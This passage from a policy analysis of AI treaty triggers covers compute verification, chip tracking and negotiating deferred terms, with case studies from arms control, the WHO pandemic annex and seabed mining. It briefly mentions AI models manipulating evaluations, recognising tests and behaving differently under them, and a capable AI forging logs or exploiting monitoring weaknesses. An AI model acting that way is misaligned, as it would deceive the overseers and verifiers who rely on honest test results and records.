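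The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can get around the vetoes only in an emergency, by immediately lowering the compute threshold. The change lasts 30 days without the Council's approval, which could stop the American run for a month. The draft leaves unclear whether the United States could veto the change sooner, or whether the Director-General could repeat it when the 30 days end. The United States couldn't dismiss the Director-General on its own, since that also takes consensus. But a second four-year term needs the consent of both countries, which gives the Director-General a reason to avoid offending either.

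A companion version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers. This version creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. No member has a veto, and most decisions take a simple majority. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could keep a lower compute threshold in force against American objections. Six members could also prevent a quorum by not attending.

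This version is far more likely to halt the American company's run, if the United States ever joins. But the United States reportedly opposes new AI oversight bodies, so it is unlikely to accept one in which six other governments could outvote it. Scher and colleagues seem to agree, since they write that decision-making power in their version reflects "underlying geopolitical realities".

The If Anyone Builds It version also has a trigger that parties judge for themselves, with much graver consequences. A party with "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. These are meant as a last resort and must be proportionate, but the council reviews them only afterwards. A government that wanted to cripple a rival's industry could claim to have the evidence. Parties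 would probably not use the clause against the United States, the leading state, even with good evidence, because bombing its data centres would risk a war.

Wagman proposes shared warning signs that would trigger shared brakes, slowing or stopping specified development steps. Her examples include fast growth in the AI research that AI systems do by themselves, unusual jumps in computing use, and "increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations". The American model in this case seems to show the last sign. But somebody still has to decide whether the attempts are becoming more sophisticated, and whether the danger is growing faster than the safeguards, which is her general test for braking.

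The United States and China can't settle by majority vote whether the condition has been met, because there are only two of them. Either government could be allowed to declare it alone, both could be required to agree, or a third party could decide. If both must agree, the United States can block the declaration to protect an American company. If one is enough, either government can stop the other's AI development whenever it likes. A panel with one American, one Chinese and a neutral chair would in practice leave the decision to the chair, and either government could stall by refusing every candidate for that position. India and Pakistan's 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers addresses that risk by letting the World Bank choose a neutral expert if the two countries can't agree on one, but India suspended the treaty in 2025.

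Governments might accept a short pause on weaker terms than a long one. A joint panel could be allowed to order a 30-day pause, with anything longer requiring both governments to agree. For a company training on 100,000 chips at 3 dollars an hour each, a false alarm would cost about 216 million dollars of computing time and shorten its lead by a month. A rival that could cause four such pauses a year would still do serious damage. Drafters could limit this by requiring the complaining country to halt its own largest training runs for the same 30 days. Beijing could still stop a model it considered dangerous, but it would gain much less from complaining in bad faith.

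## Verifying the facts behind a trigger

Before a panel can order a pause, someone has to measure what a training run or a model did, and every measurement has some error. If the parties can measure a quantity only to within a factor of two, they will argue about that factor even if the treaty states the limit exactly. The United States and the Soviet Union had this kind of argument about the size of Soviet nuclear tests for most of the 1980s.

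### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The choice of limit had little to do with what could be measured. A Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974 76* (2007) that his delegation left the figure to the two leaders. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100, and Henry Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 because the Secretary of Defense insisted on it. Seismic stations abroad could readily monitor any of these limits.

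Neither country could observe the other's yields directly. Each recorded the seismic waves from a test and worked backwards from their magnitude $M$ to the yield $q$ in kilotons:

$$M = A + B \log_{10} q + \text{bias correction}$$

$A$ and $B$ are constants that scientists fit to past explosions of known yield. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in kilotons. If $B$ is 0.8, for example, an error of 0.3 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 2.4. The 0.8 is illustrative because the United States kept its own value of $B$ secret.

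The bias correction accounts for differences in geology. American scientists had fitted the formula to tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same yield. The United States had seen this effect on its own territory in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

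Even with a correction, the remaining uncertainty was usually estimated at a factor of two. If the reading was 150 kilotons, the true yield would lie between 75 and 300 kilotons 95% of the time.

The Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed incorrect claims of Soviet cheating to a failure to account properly for the geology. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but so did about as many American tests when scientists applied the same methods to them. This would be expected if both countries sometimes tested at the limit, because about half of those tests would produce estimates above it.

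The drafters had expected some trouble of this kind, and what became known as the "whoops" clause allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. The two countries were also to exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests from each testing area, which would have let each side calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and the US Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The United States therefore went without the data that might have settled those doubts. The exchange took place in June 1988, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this delay by making calibration data due on signature.

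Later in 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and the results broadly confirmed the seismologists' correction. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to measure the other's tests if their planned yield was above 50 kilotons, either at the test site or from seismic stations inside the other country. On site, inspectors lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the wave's speed gives the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. The host has to admit foreign staff and equipment for each on-site measurement.

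The Senate consented in September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before ratification.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the delay came mainly from a dispute inside the US government over whether to limit testing at all, and that opponents of a full ban exaggerated the uncertainty. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a ban. But the US government had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in 1974, and the methods had improved since then, so the accuracy of the measurements alone doesn't explain why the government later found them inadequate.

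### The level at which a party may complain

An agreement can set the reading at which a party may complain higher than the limit itself. This produces fewer false alarms and more missed cases. For a true yield $q$, a complaint level $c$ and an uncertainty factor $F$ (2 for the seismic method, 1.3 for the cable), the chance of a reading high enough for a complaint is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(1.96 \times \frac{\ln (c/q)}{\ln F}\right)$$

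where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the error is random. The table compares a legal test of exactly 150 kilotons with an illegal one of 300.

| A party may complain above | Legal test prompts a complaint, factor 2 | Illegal test escapes, factor 2 | Legal test prompts a complaint, factor 1.3 | Illegal test escapes, factor 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 2.5% | 50% | Under 0.1% |
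| 200 kilotons | 21% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 250 kilotons | 7% | 30% | Under 0.1% | 9% |
| 300 kilotons | 2.5% | 50% | Under 0.1% | 50% |

No complaint level is satisfactory with the seismic method. At 200 kilotons, a fifth of the legal tests at the limit would lead to a complaint, and an eighth of the tests at twice the limit would not. With the cable, both errors almost disappear at 200 kilotons. Better measurement reduces both kinds of error, whereas changing the complaint level reduces one but increases the other.

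Repeated tests also help. If a country carried out ten tests at the same yield, the average of the ten readings would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.25, even with the seismic method. But averaging reduces only random error. If every reading is too high because the formula was made for a different kind of rock, the average will also be too high, and having ten tests will make it look more certain than it is.

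An AI agreement would have fewer estimates to average, because a developer may carry out only one or two of its largest training runs a year. Much of the error would also be systematic, so averaging would not remove it. For example, an inspector who wrongly assumes that a company's chips run at half their full speed will make the same mistake every time.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on what a complaint leads to. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a technical proposal for checking AI data centres, warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if one side treats every technical bug as a deliberate violation. It recommends that the two sides agree in advance on escalating steps of disclosure and investigation, ending in a finding of error or malice. Drafters could then set a low complaint level for the first step, such as a written question, and a much higher one for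 a halt.

### What inspectors could check for AI

Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, observe that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can tell if the others are complying. The methods differ a good deal in how ready they are and in how much they expose:

| Fact | How to check it | State of the methods in late 2026 | Secrets at risk |
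|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Factory records, a register, counts on site | Analysts can trace most chips to an owner but far fewer to a building | Customers, order sizes, military purchases |
| Data-centre power | Satellite images, grid records, meters | Usable now for large sites | Which sites matter most and when they are busy |
| Training compute | Declarations, meters, re-running parts of a run | Declarations are possible now; re-running is at the research stage | Code, training data, weights |
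| Split of compute between uses | Job logs, classification, audit | Detailed proposals | Product plans, research priorities, customer data |
| Test results | Independent testers with access to the model | In use, mostly by agreement with the developer | The model, dangerous knowledge, the tests themselves |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, including those of Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. It finds that the proposals concentrate on monitoring chips inspectors already know about. Tracking new chips and finding hidden ones get less attention, even though a cheat would presumably avoid the monitored chips.

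### Chips and power

The research group Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to a company but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so inspectors with legal powers should do much better. But inspectors who found 99 per cent of the chips would still miss about 200,000, enough to fill 200 clusters of 1,000.

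New chips are easier to follow because their production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies could record every chip and follow it to its data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips because finding rogue data centres looks difficult.

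A chip could also help confirm its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method can show that a chip has left a continent, but not which building it is in. It works only if nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

Outside estimates made without such access can change a lot. In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of China's compute was in data centres abroad, which Chinese firms used remotely. In November, its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put the share at about a fifth. Some of the drop may be real, but if a treaty duty began when a country got a quarter of its compute from abroad, the two estimates would lead to opposite conclusions about whether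 the duty applied.

Power use gives a second check. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A thousand H100s need only about 1 megawatt, which many factories and hospitals also use. A meter inside the building is far more accurate and shows how heavily the chips are being used, but it does not show what they are computing.

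Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as an agreement's compute threshold falls, the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to become unworkable. This is a problem because a cap has to fall every year to keep pace with better algorithms. By contrast, the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests became easier to verify between 1974 and 1990, because the limit stayed the same while the instruments improved.

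### Training compute

If inspectors know how many chips a developer used and for how long, they can estimate the compute:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{seconds}$$

The third factor, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, is the hardest to verify. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations a second, run for 30 days. The run takes $5.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP if they achieve 20 per cent of their peak and $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ if they achieve 50 per cent. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ lies between the two, so an inspector who knew only the chips and the dates couldn't tell whether the run had crossed it. Meters on the chips or their power supply would narrow the range.

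Even perfect measurements of compute don't settle which work counts as part of a training run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) names this as one of the main difficulties and proposes seven principles for an accounting standard that is hard to game and doesn't discourage responsible risk management. For example, if compute used to make a model safer counts towards a limit, developers have a reason to use less compute for safety.

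A stronger check is to re-run parts of the training. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in between. An inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training in each from the copy saved at its start, and checks that the result matches the next copy. Suppose the developer splits a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 100 of them. If the inspector repeats 20, the chance of picking at least one false interval is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent, and the check uses about 2 per cent of the original run's computation. The match is never quite exact, because computers round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector again has to decide how large a difference counts as a breach. The check also can't reveal a run that the developer never declared.

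Re-running the training also exposes more than any other method, because whoever does it needs the code, the data and the weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes confining that work to a sealed environment next to the data centre. Network taps would record traffic in and out of the developer's machines, the environment would recompute some of it, and inspectors would receive only a disclosure in a format both sides had agreed on. Neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment.

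The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the facts that states could verify now or in the near future. That is true of amounts at declared sites, but full verification is still some way off. In August 2026, IFP was still recommending that the US government coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre and set up research programmes on verification. Scher and Thiergart point out that, in the longer term, it may be very hard to build mechanisms that withstand highly capable AI. A developer with a better model than the inspectors have could use it to forge logs or find weaknesses in the monitoring equipment.

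### How a company divides its compute

The most detailed plan for checking the split of compute between uses comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours, the user and the model or code involved.
2. AI systems and staff classify each job by whether it helps to make models more capable. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how many chips are idle.
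3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of, say, 30 projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In one example, a company uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities and 19 per cent for serving customers. After a slowdown, it uses 20 per cent for capabilities and 51 per cent for serving customers.

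Dean and Larsen reduce the labelling problem by counting any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder for a company to pass off product development as safety research, but genuine safety work that makes a model more useful also counts against the company. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. The 30 published projects are a useful check on mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, a random sample of 30 projects, weighted by compute, would include at least one mislabelled project 96 per cent of the time, although a reader would have to recognise it from the company's own description.

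Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method above isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This figure is a projected limit for a stronger system, and nobody has measured it in a working audit. In their one-line summary of it, they also don't specify what the 6 per cent is a share of.

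The right level for a trigger depends on whether the error in a company's reported compute use is a percentage of all its compute or of the reported amount. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider a cap of 15 per cent. Suppose a company with a million chips reports using 150,000 for capabilities work, which puts it at the cap. If the error is 6 per cent of all its compute, it could be using 210,000. If the error is 6 per cent of the reported amount, it could be using 159,000. A complaint level of 17 per cent would make sense in the second case but would prompt many false alarms in the first. The proposal is new, and Larsen and Dean write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

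Some of the weaknesses don't require anyone to lie. Over time, a company could start using outside providers whose chips are missing from its logs, or its staff could start labeling doubtful jobs in whichever way keeps it under the cap. Some customers' contracts also forbid the company to keep their data, so the logs contain no transcripts of their work. To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where errors carry legal liability, eventually in financial disclosures.

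*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI needs audits of this kind, including plans that don't mention compute. For example, if a treaty made companies wait before using a new model internally, a company could run the model on unmonitored chips. A rival government may want more than a published total, though, because it has little reason to trust an auditor hired by the company.

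### Test results

To rely on a test result, the other parties have to know that the testers had the right model, that they ran the test as agreed, and that nobody changed the scores. Whether they had the right model is the easiest to check. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and inspectors can compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. Testers from both countries could then run the same tests in a sealed room and release only whether the score passed the threshold.

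Testing frontier models is a more mature method than most because independent organisations already do it, though usually by agreement with the developer. Letting a rival government's experts test them would be a much bigger step. A test for help with biological weapons can itself reveal dangerous knowledge, and a developer that sees the test in advance can prepare for it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that testers found one leading model could recognise tests about half the time.

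### Claims of shortage and of no spare capacity

Under a sharing trigger, a party claiming a shortage has a reason to overstate it, and suppliers have a reason to deny having anything to spare. An audit designed to catch hidden training runs would not detect either kind of false claim.

A borrower can exaggerate its shortage without falsifying any readings. Suppose a member of the invented lending scheme owns 100,000 chips and rents 45,000 more in its listed data centres for a year. Its twelve-month average rises to 145,000. When the rental ends, its capacity falls to 100,000, or 69 per cent of that average, and its partners owe it a loan. The loan would never end, because the member can't reach 85 per cent of 145,000 with its own chips. The drafters could leave short rentals out of the average, but a member could get the same result by selling old chips or closing a data centre for repairs.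 The inspectors would therefore need to examine why capacity fell as well as by how much, as the International Energy Agency did after Sweden's request in 1979.

On the supplier's side, Dean and Larsen's accounts would include the share of compute that is idle, which is 7 per cent in their example. For a lender with 400,000 chips, that would be 28,000 chips, well above the 8,000 it owes. But the idle category includes chips on standby to replace failed ones, chips under repair and new racks that aren't yet in service, and the lender can say that it needs all of them. It can also fill idle chips with jobs of little value, such as generating training data it may never use, and the logs would show only that the chips were busy.

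It is therefore safer to base the duty on total capacity, as the invented clause does with its 2 per cent, than on spare capacity. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge whether the owner needs them. However, a lender with no spare capacity has to interrupt real work.

The incentives also suggest who should bear the burden of proof. The agreement can require a borrower to open its logs before it receives anything, and it could presume that any supplier that refuses an audit has capacity to lend. According to ChinaTalk, the American export rule of November 2026 similarly treats a data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation.

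Honest borrowers may still hesitate to apply, because applying would reveal to rivals and investors that they are short of computing power. An auditor could reduce this problem by keeping the logs confidential and telling the lenders only whether the condition was met and how much computing power they owed.

### Should drafters write only what they can verify?

The history of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty seems to support a strict rule that agreements should leave out any condition the other side can't check. Accusations based on poor measurements damage trust even when nobody has cheated, and a government that expects such accusations may refuse to sign. The rule also protects a careful party from keeping a promise that a less careful rival quietly breaks.

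The usual objection to this rule is that drafters will choose what they can measure over what matters. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) makes a version of this argument about American and European laws that use compute as a proxy for risk. It argues that small models in sensitive settings can do as much harm as large general ones, and proposes looking instead at how people use a model and whether its training data suits that use. This argument is much stronger for national law than for a treaty, because a domestic regulator can demand the documents to check this but a foreign government generally can't, and there is no standard way to measure training data.

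The two countries carried out about 500 underground explosions between the date the nuclear treaty took effect and its ratification, so its limit of 150 kilotons restrained them very little. Verification did not require such a weak limit, because they could also have monitored one of 75 kilotons, which would have affected more weapons. Van der Vink and Paine write that the most likely reason for choosing 150 was that it had so little effect on the American weapons programme.

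For AI, the conflict between measurable and relevant conditions is more real, since nobody can yet measure a model's danger directly. The strict rule makes most sense for burdensome duties. If a condition can halt a company's work for six months, the other side should be able to check it. A condition that is relevant but hard to verify, such as signs that a model is deceiving its evaluators, can still oblige a party to answer questions or admit inspectors, because a false alarm would then do little harm.

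The parties can also tolerate more measurement error when a state would gain little by cheating. In 1974 the American government accepted a factor of two error partly because designers could certify a warhead without testing it at full yield, so a state would have gained little from a single test slightly over the limit. But a single hidden training run might give a state a model that none of its rivals has, so those rivals would have good reason to insist on much more accurate measurement.

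## Leaving the trigger to a later negotiation

If drafters can't find a condition that is both relevant and verifiable, the parties can sign the main agreement and negotiate the trigger later. The third version of the hypothetical lending clause gave members two years to negotiate it. Such a clause binds them to less than most readers would expect.

### A duty to negotiate and a duty to agree

The leading recent case on whether a state has a duty to negotiate is Bolivia's claim against Chile over access to the Pacific. Bolivia lost that access in a war that began in 1879, and a treaty of 1904 fixed the border. Over the next century, Chilean governments repeatedly said they were willing to discuss giving Bolivia a route to the sea under Bolivian sovereignty. In 2013 Bolivia asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, to rule that Chile was legally obliged to negotiate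 one. Bolivia relied on diplomatic notes and joint declarations, and on Chile's statements, its silence at certain moments and the expectations it had created.

In *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), the International Court of Justice rejected, by twelve votes to three, Bolivia's arguments that Chile had a duty to negotiate. States may start and stop talks as they please, and they have a duty to negotiate only if they meant to bind themselves. A court looks for that intention in the words they used, the subject and the conditions they set for the talks. Chile had expressed a political willingness to look for a solution, but this was not enough to create a legal duty.

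A state that has a duty to negotiate must do so in good faith. It must give reasonable regard to the other side's interests, and it can't insist on its own position without considering any change. The arbitral tribunal in a 1957 dispute between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux gave examples of bad faith: breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, ignoring agreed procedures and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals.

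The ICJ has repeated a principle from 1931 that a duty to negotiate does not include a duty to reach agreement. States can accept the stronger duty, and in 1996 the Court read the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as requiring its parties both to negotiate in good faith and to achieve nuclear disarmament. Thirty years later, the nuclear powers still have their weapons. The Marshall Islands brought cases over this duty in 2014, but the Court dismissed them in 2016 without ruling on whether any state had breached it.

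The lending clause would pass the Court's first test, since "shall negotiate" and a two-year deadline show that the members meant to be bound. A member that refused to attend the talks would break the clause, but one that came to every session, offered compromises and still hadn't accepted a threshold after two years probably would not. Even if the clause obliged the members to agree, a court would not normally choose the threshold for them, though it could declare them in breach and order them to resume negotiations.

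### The pathogen annex

WHO's members spent three years negotiating a pandemic agreement and adopted it on 20 May 2025 without its most contested part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and the companies that used them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Governments set the annex aside so that they could adopt the rest of the agreement, according to CNA's *WHO chief urges countries to complete pandemic agreement* (2026).

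The text adopted by WHO (2025) settles part of the sharing trigger. The duty to supply starts when the Director-General determines that there is a pandemic emergency. Each participating manufacturer must then give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production as it comes off the line. It must donate at least 10 per cent of its production, and WHO can buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices.

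The agreement leaves the annex to define which pathogens the system covers and which companies count as "participating", so the 20 per cent applies to no company until the annex does so.

Countries also can't sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopts the annex, and the agreement enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. This gives leverage to countries that want a strong annex, because richer countries can't secure the duties on preventing pandemics first and leave vaccine sharing for later. But it also delays provisions on research funding and local production that have little to do with the dispute. If a pandemic emergency comes before the agreement is in force, the Assembly's resolution only urges governments to act voluntarily.

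The working group had until May 2026 to deliver the annex but ran out of time. In March, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had warned delegates against the "dangerous temptation" of asking for more time, because a worsening political climate would make agreement harder. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026) reports that at the end of April the draft was 17 pages long and contained 450 pairs of square brackets, which mark wording that the negotiators have not agreed on.

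WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola on 17 May, the day before the Assembly opened, but the Assembly still ended without an annex. It extended the talks to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026 if the negotiators finished early. After their ninth meeting, in November, members reaffirmed the May 2027 date. They plan three more rounds in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

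### What the two sides disagree about

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the September 2026 draft definition of "pathogen with pandemic potential". The definition covers any pathogen that could spread steadily among humans and cause a pandemic emergency, and then refers to a list of named pathogens and to new pathogens that meet certain criteria. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports the developing countries' position.

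Negotiators disagree about whether the definition should use "including" or "comprised of" before these two groups. If it uses "including", the groups are only examples, and somebody will have to decide whether another pathogen fits the general wording. "Comprised of" would exclude any pathogen outside the two groups from the system. Most developed countries want "including", while many developing countries want "comprised of" so that they know the system's limits.

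Both positions make sense. A country that has to hand over every pathogen within the definition wants to know what it is promising, while one that wants early access to samples doesn't want to miss any because a pathogen wasn't listed. Good criteria for new pathogens might satisfy both. But in September the negotiators had yet to discuss the provisions that would contain the list and the criteria, so they too had put off the part that decides the annex's scope.

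Countries also disagree about milder outbreaks. Ramakrishnan reports that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but would not commit to supplying health products at that stage. A delegate from a developing country replied that his side could not accept duties to share samples and sequences without early benefits.

A third dispute is about when a country must report what it has found. Many countries, particularly developed ones, propose notifying WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union wants to stop countries from withholding a report because nobody is in danger yet. Others answer that scientists sometimes find a new virus in a remote animal population, where it poses no immediate risk to people, and that the country should assess the risk before reporting. The 24-hour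 limit would have an uncertain starting point, because it would run only from when somebody decides that the pathogen has pandemic potential.

The largest dispute is over when a company becomes bound to share benefits. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that in December 2025 more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that users would sign when they receive a sample or sequence. The EU and other industrialised countries object to binding every user to full contractual duties from the earliest research. They argue that this could slow research, burden small companies and push users to get their data elsewhere.

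The two groups have since put forward rival systems. The African countries' "federated" model would leave samples and raw data under the control of the countries that provide them, and would bind users early. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases and offer several kinds of access. An earlier informal version let users choose between an open route and a closed one, and only the closed route bound them to share benefits. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, objects in *Intergovernmental Working Group on the WHO Pandemic Agreement (IGWG)* (2026) that this would make benefit-sharing optional for some users. It also wants countries' duties to share to begin only once a minimum number of manufacturers have joined, which would add a second trigger ahead of the first.

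### Why neither side has hurried

Developing countries have a strong reason to hold out, because a genetic sequence can't be taken back once others have copied it. The contract signed at access is their main source of bargaining power. The African Group told the Assembly in May that waiting to sign contracts until products exist and are patented is "procrastination" (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026, *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries*). Namibia added that members could not leave the contracts to a later conference of the parties, which would have deferred them a second time.

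The EU and its allies worry about binding their laboratories and companies to rules that turn out to be unworkable. Another year of delay does them little harm as long as no pandemic occurs, because researchers can still get many sequences from public databases. A pandemic would harm developing countries much more, since they would again have no right to a share of the vaccines. This gives them a reason to settle sooner, and Brazil and Botswana did call for a conclusion within 2026. But many other members cautioned against rushing. They expect to live with the annex for decades, which gives them the incentive Fearon described to fight over its terms.

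Delay also gives governments time to sign separate deals that reduce what the annex will eventually cover. The United States left WHO in January 2026 and has been making its own deals with some African countries, which may let pathogen data pass outside the PABS system, according to Medicines Law & Policy.

### The seabed's two-year rule

Negotiators of the law of the sea tried to prevent endless delay with a deadline. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, under an International Seabed Authority. Nobody was ready to mine them, so the member states left the detailed mining rules for later. A 1994 agreement set out what would happen if a company wanted to start before the rules existed:

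1. A member state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract asks the Authority's Council to finish the rules.
2. The Council has two years to adopt them.
3. If it fails and an application is pending, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" the application, using the convention's general principles and any provisional rules.

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, made this request in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The company wanted to collect metal-rich nodules from the seabed between Hawaii and Mexico. The Council had not adopted the rules when the two years ended on 9 July 2023.

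The deadline was precise, but its consequence was unclear. Governments disagreed about whether "consider and provisionally approve" obliged the Council to approve a plan or left it free to refuse. They also disagreed about how the usual procedure would apply. Under that procedure, a plan recommended by the Authority's expert commission goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council, with a majority in each of its interest groups, votes against it. An applicant with the commission's support would therefore start with a large advantage.

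The Council avoided answering these questions. In 2023 it said that commercial mining should not take place without agreed rules and set a new target of adopting them in 2025, which it also missed. The rules were still in draft at the start of 2026, and the Council does not seem to have adopted them since.

The rule sped up the talks, and the Council met for many more weeks a year than before. It also mobilised opponents of mining. Hardly any government was calling for a moratorium or a pause when Nauru made its request, but about forty were by the end of 2025. The threat of mining without rules persuaded many of them to oppose any mining for now, which leaves them little reason to finish the rules.

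The Metals Company never made the application that would have tested the clause. The United States is not a party to the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining under a 1980 American law. The company's US subsidiary applied for an American permit within days. In January 2026 the US ocean agency merged two stages of the permit process into one, and the company filed a combined application. The two-year rule had given the company bargaining power over the Council, but it stopped seeking the Council's approval once it had a faster alternative. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a developer could move its training to a country outside the agreement while the parties were still discussing the threshold.

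### Why deferral worked for ozone

The ozone treaties are the best argument for deferring the trigger. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 did not require its parties to cut any chemical. They promised only to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", which each could interpret for itself. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required parties to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and then halve it by the end of the century.

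The negotiating countries could not have agreed on CFC cuts in 1985. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, which the United States had largely done in 1978. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it already had, and its factories were running below that cap. Each side had proposed a rule that would cost the other more. They signed the Vienna Convention anyway, which gave them a forum and a common scientific programme while they continued to argue about the size of the cuts.

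Several conditions helped the negotiators finish quickly. They had a target date from the start, because the conference that adopted the convention also asked the UN Environment Programme to convene talks on a CFC protocol and aim to complete it in 1987. Two months after the conference, British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. Members of the US Congress were threatening to restrict imports from countries that didn't act. A small number of companies made all the CFCs, and governments could measure the quantities in tonnes.

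Climate negotiators copied the method under much worse conditions, since almost every business used fossil fuels and there was no cheap substitute. The 1992 framework convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol took until 2005 to enter into force, and the United States never joined.

Like CFC production, frontier AI is concentrated in a few companies, which make the advanced chips and train the largest models. In other ways it is closer to climate change. A chemical company could replace CFCs with another product and keep its customers, but an AI company has no substitute for its next model. Governments also disagree about the danger of AI much more than they did about ozone depletion after 1985. A serious AI accident might narrow that disagreement, as the ozone hole did, but drafters can't count on one happening in time for the later negotiation.

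### How long the missing terms took

The table compares four terms that negotiators left for later. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 left the rules for trading emission reductions between countries to later talks. Governments missed their 2018 and 2019 target dates for agreeing on these rules, mainly because they disagreed about old credits from the Kyoto system and about how to stop two countries from counting the same reduction. They agreed on the main rules in Glasgow in November 2021 and on the remaining details three years later.

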